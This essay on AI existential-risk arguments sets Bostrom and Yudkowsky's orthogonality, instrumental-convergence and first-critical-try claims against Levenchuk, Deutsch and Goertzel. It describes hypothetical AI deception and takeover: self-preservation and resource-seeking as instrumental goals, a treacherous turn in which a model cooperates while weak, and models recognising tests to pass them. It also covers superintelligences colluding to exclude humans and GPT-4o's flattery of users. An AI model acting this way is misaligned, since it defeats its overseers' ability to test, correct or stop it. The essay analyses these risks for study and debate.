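Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case for AI as an existential risk to a wide audience. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with its president, Nate Soares. Their argument has no standard version. Yudkowsky begins *AGI Ruin* (2022) by admitting that he had tried and failed several times to write it up, and critics, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), complain that a standard version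 is missing. Most versions rely on three claims: that intelligence and goals can vary independently, that power and survival are useful for most goals, and that people may not get a second try after the first serious failure.

### Can a highly intelligent system have any goal?

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could therefore be superb at planning and have no final goal except making paperclips. The thesis rules out the idea that a clever enough machine would be bound to discover what is right and do it, but it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build a system with paperclips as its only goal.

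In Levenchuk's account of agency, an agent predicts future states of itself and the world, thinks of ways to improve them, chooses the best idea and carries it out. This account also doesn't limit what the agent may regard as an improvement, so Levenchuk's framework is compatible with orthogonality, but that doesn't show that Levenchuk accepts it.

David Deutsch, one of Levenchuk's main influences, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and that moral knowledge grows through guesswork and criticism, as science does. On that view, a mind that could invent new science could also criticise its own goals, so it would be unlikely to stay fixed on paperclips. Levenchuk calls Karl Popper's theory of knowledge, with Deutsch's corrections, essential, but doesn't apply it to the goals of AI. Bostrom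 has a good reply to Deutsch's view, which is that an agent considering a new goal will judge it by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser would expect fewer paperclips from a successor that cared about something else, so it would have reason to keep its goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that training gives a model goals that match, at best, what its developers rewarded rather than what they had in mind. A reader's summary of their book, posted under *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, gives the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid flattery.

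Levenchuk tells a similar story without any AI. A customer orders a copper heat exchanger. The factory's engineers notice that thinner walls would save copper and transfer heat better, so they deliver an "improved" version as a bonus. When the customer turns it on, the walls vibrate louder than a concert organ. The engineers meant well and achieved the aim they knew about, but nobody had mentioned noise.

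Those engineers would presumably rebuild the heat exchanger if the customer complained, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would understand the complaint but have no reason to act on it. This is why Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defines the problem as how to build advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world, which would take more than obedience to the customer. Levenchuk's course comes close to this definition when it counts a project's victims among the people whose concerns matter.

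### Power and survival as means to other ends

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An AI whose goal is to prove a theorem and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if they were switched off. Bostrom's list of these intermediate goals includes self-preservation, protection of one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

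The danger to people therefore doesn't depend on malice. According to ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*, Yudkowsky said on the *Hard Fork* podcast that something "very, very powerful and indifferent to you" generally destroys you, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

Levenchuk comes closest to agreeing with Bostrom and Yudkowsky on how inventively agents pursue their goals. The course page describes agents, including AI agents, as "devilishly inventive in achieving their preferred state of the world", able to learn new skills, change their own bodies and rearrange their surroundings. In Levenchuk's examples, one participant in a project negotiates extra funding. Another commits fraud, hoping that nobody will notice, or that anyone who does can't act without suffering serious damage. Bostrom would recognise the funding as resource acquisition and the fraudster's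 protection as a kind of power.

Levenchuk also imagines the left booster of a rocket persuading the right booster to fly to the Moon instead of Mars, because the trip would be quicker and easier. Real boosters don't do this, but intelligent agents often do. He concludes that engineers should be careful about using ordinary hardware and software methods on systems that contain people or AI.

The agents in these examples, however, are fairly evenly matched. They can bargain with one another, inspect one another's work and go to court. Bostrom is concerned about an AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that it could overrule everyone else, and Levenchuk's page doesn't cover that case. A reader who accepts Levenchuk's picture might expect rival AI systems to keep each other in check, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that superintelligent systems could reach agreements that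 exclude humans. The story of the boosters makes such an agreement easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

Levenchuk's use of the free energy principle adds little support to the premise that AI will protect itself. In the 2022 discussion, Levenchuk writes that an agent needs models of the world and of itself to stay stable as the world changes. But technicians and a power company keep a server running, so the AI program on it can persist without any effort of its own. Bostrom's argument for the premise requires only an AI that makes plans and can see that being switched off would ruin them, not one with a built-in urge to survive. Criticism of the free energy principle therefore does little to weaken the premise.

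### When nobody is left to learn from a failure

Yudkowsky's most distinctive claim is that developers must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try". In *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems, whose failures people survive. He thinks humanity would eventually find methods that work if it could start again after every disaster. In his view, the problem is deadly mainly because a strong enough AI would kill the people who might have learned from its failure.

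Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers mostly can't repair after launch. NASA could not recover the Mars Polar Lander, Leveson's example of an accident without a broken part. The comparison has a limit, though, because NASA's engineers had stayed on Earth and could study the loss. In 2008 they landed Phoenix, a craft of closely related design. Levenchuk's continuous development also depends on the constructor outliving the failed version and being able to improve the stored design.

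Levenchuk's course page makes a related assumption explicit, that the best engineering and management methods keep inevitable errors from disabling a system or forcing people to rebuild it from scratch. The advice to learn from failure therefore applies to failures that people can recover from. Yudkowsky could accept this advice and still deny that it applies to superintelligence. They disagree on a factual question, whether AI failures will stay recoverable until developers have learned enough from them.

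There is a good case that most lessons from harmless AI systems will carry over to dangerous ones if developers improve AI in small steps, because the last harmless version will resemble the first dangerous one. Deceiving people is also a skill, so the first AI systems to try it will probably do it badly and get caught. The flattering version of GPT-4o is an encouraging example. OpenAI's tests failed to stop its release in April 2025, but users complained and the company withdrew it within days.

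Digital copying also helps, because developers can run the same model through thousands of staged situations or go back to last month's version, neither of which an employer can do with an employee. Levenchuk compares managing a large system of agents to the work of a forester, who doesn't decide where each tree grows but can prevent a fire. Putting out many small fires also teaches a forester a lot about large ones.

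The argument against this is that some failures may not happen on a small scale first. A weak AI has no chance to seize control, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Bostrom calls this problem the "treacherous turn". While an AI is weak, cooperating serves its goals, whatever they are, because its developers would retrain or delete it if it misbehaved, but that reason disappears once it is strong. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, was easy to catch because the people who complained about it saw it directly.

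A clean test record is stronger evidence that a model is trustworthy if a deceptive model would be more likely to fail the tests. Suppose developers think a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or deceptive. If a deceptive model gives itself away in 1% of tests, its chance of getting through 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model that passes them all is then only about 5% likely to be deceptive. But if a deceptive model can recognise every test, passing all 300 leaves the probability at 50%.

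If the developers do catch the model and retrain it until the bad behaviour stops, they may have removed its motive or taught it to hide the motive better. If both are equally likely, and a model that hides its motive would misbehave in only 0.1% of tests, then 300 more clean tests still leave a 43% chance that the model is hiding its motive. A small failure is a valuable warning only if developers can find its cause, which probably requires evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour.

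Barnett and colleagues call the stories of doom unfalsifiable. The treacherous turn is an obvious target for this complaint, because an AI that behaves badly seems to confirm the danger and an AI that behaves well may be biding its time. Levenchuk follows Popper, but in *Towards a Third-Generation Systems Ontology*, the blog version of the ontology paper, he accepts refutation by reasoning as well as by experiment. By that standard, a critic can't dismiss Yudkowsky's argument because there is no safe experiment to test it, and has to find the mistake in it instead.

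The argument would be much weaker if researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings, or if several generations of increasingly capable AI had real opportunities to seize power and did not take them. Neither result would settle the question, since a later model could differ from all the earlier ones, but both would be evidence about how likely a treacherous turn is.

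### Irreversible actions and pauses

Levenchuk doesn't recommend learning by trial and error in every situation. The July 2026 guide to the First Principles Framework has a section on actions that are expensive, relevant to safety or hard to reverse. Levenchuk says a team should first ask which uncertainty prevents it from committing responsibly to such an action. The team can trace the evidence behind a claim, or write down what it is prepared to guarantee, within what limits, and when the guarantee lapses. It can then go ahead, refuse, try something smaller first or take another route. Levenchuk adds that being ready to act doesn't give the team permission to do so.

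Applied to training a much more capable AI, these rules could lead to a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. If tests on weaker models can't support a guarantee about the stronger one, an honest team would record that it has no guarantee and would not proceed. But the guide lets the team decide how much evidence is enough, which is what AI developers and their critics disagree about. It also governs only the teams that adopt it, so if one company stopped under these rules, a competitor could still continue.

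Competition of this kind is one reason people have called for a pause that covers every developer. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The total later passed 30,000, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

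Levenchuk's "continuous everything" can allow for a pause in adding capabilities. In his account, architects and developers are in permanent conflict, and a pause would give the architects time to repair safeguards that had not kept up with the developers' work. Six months might be enough to separate an agent's activity logs from the model or to build a better set of tests. A pause would not help with problems that appear only in more capable systems, because nobody would be building those systems during it. Yudkowsky's ban would avoid the dangerous experiment altogether, but it would also forgo whatever good the AI would have done, and it would work only if governments could enforce it everywhere.

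### Goertzel's open-ended alternative

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has made the objection that Levenchuk's readers might expect from him. Goertzel's 2015 review of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's collected essays, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, contrasts both with the work of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as "open-ended".

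Goertzel argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an AI as a machine for maximising a fixed reward and then treat the dangers of that design as dangers of AI in general. In his view, an open-ended intelligence would develop together with its surroundings, and its goals would change as it grew. He grants that the argument for existential risk has some logical basis, but objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show a disaster to be possible and then write as though they had shown it to be likely.

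Levenchuk shares some of this outlook, and the ontology paper compares continuous development to research on open-endedness in biology. But Levenchuk's course page describes agents that have preferences and pursue them with great ingenuity, at times by fraud, which is closer to Bostrom's view than to Goertzel's.

Goertzel is right that a possible disaster is not necessarily a probable one, and the orthogonality thesis is the clearest example. His point about reward is less convincing now, because AI companies routinely use rewards to train their most capable models. A model trained with rewards does not necessarily become a reward maximiser, but the design that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky is no longer purely theoretical.

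An open-ended process also may not be safe for its participants. Biological evolution is the standard example of open-endedness, and more than 99% of the species it has produced are extinct. On his course page, Levenchuk suggests, as a point about terminology, that "agenthood" would be a better word than "humanity" for the largest system of agents, since that system now includes AI. But if AI agents replaced people and went on developing, agenthood would have survived, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky would call that an existential catastrophe.
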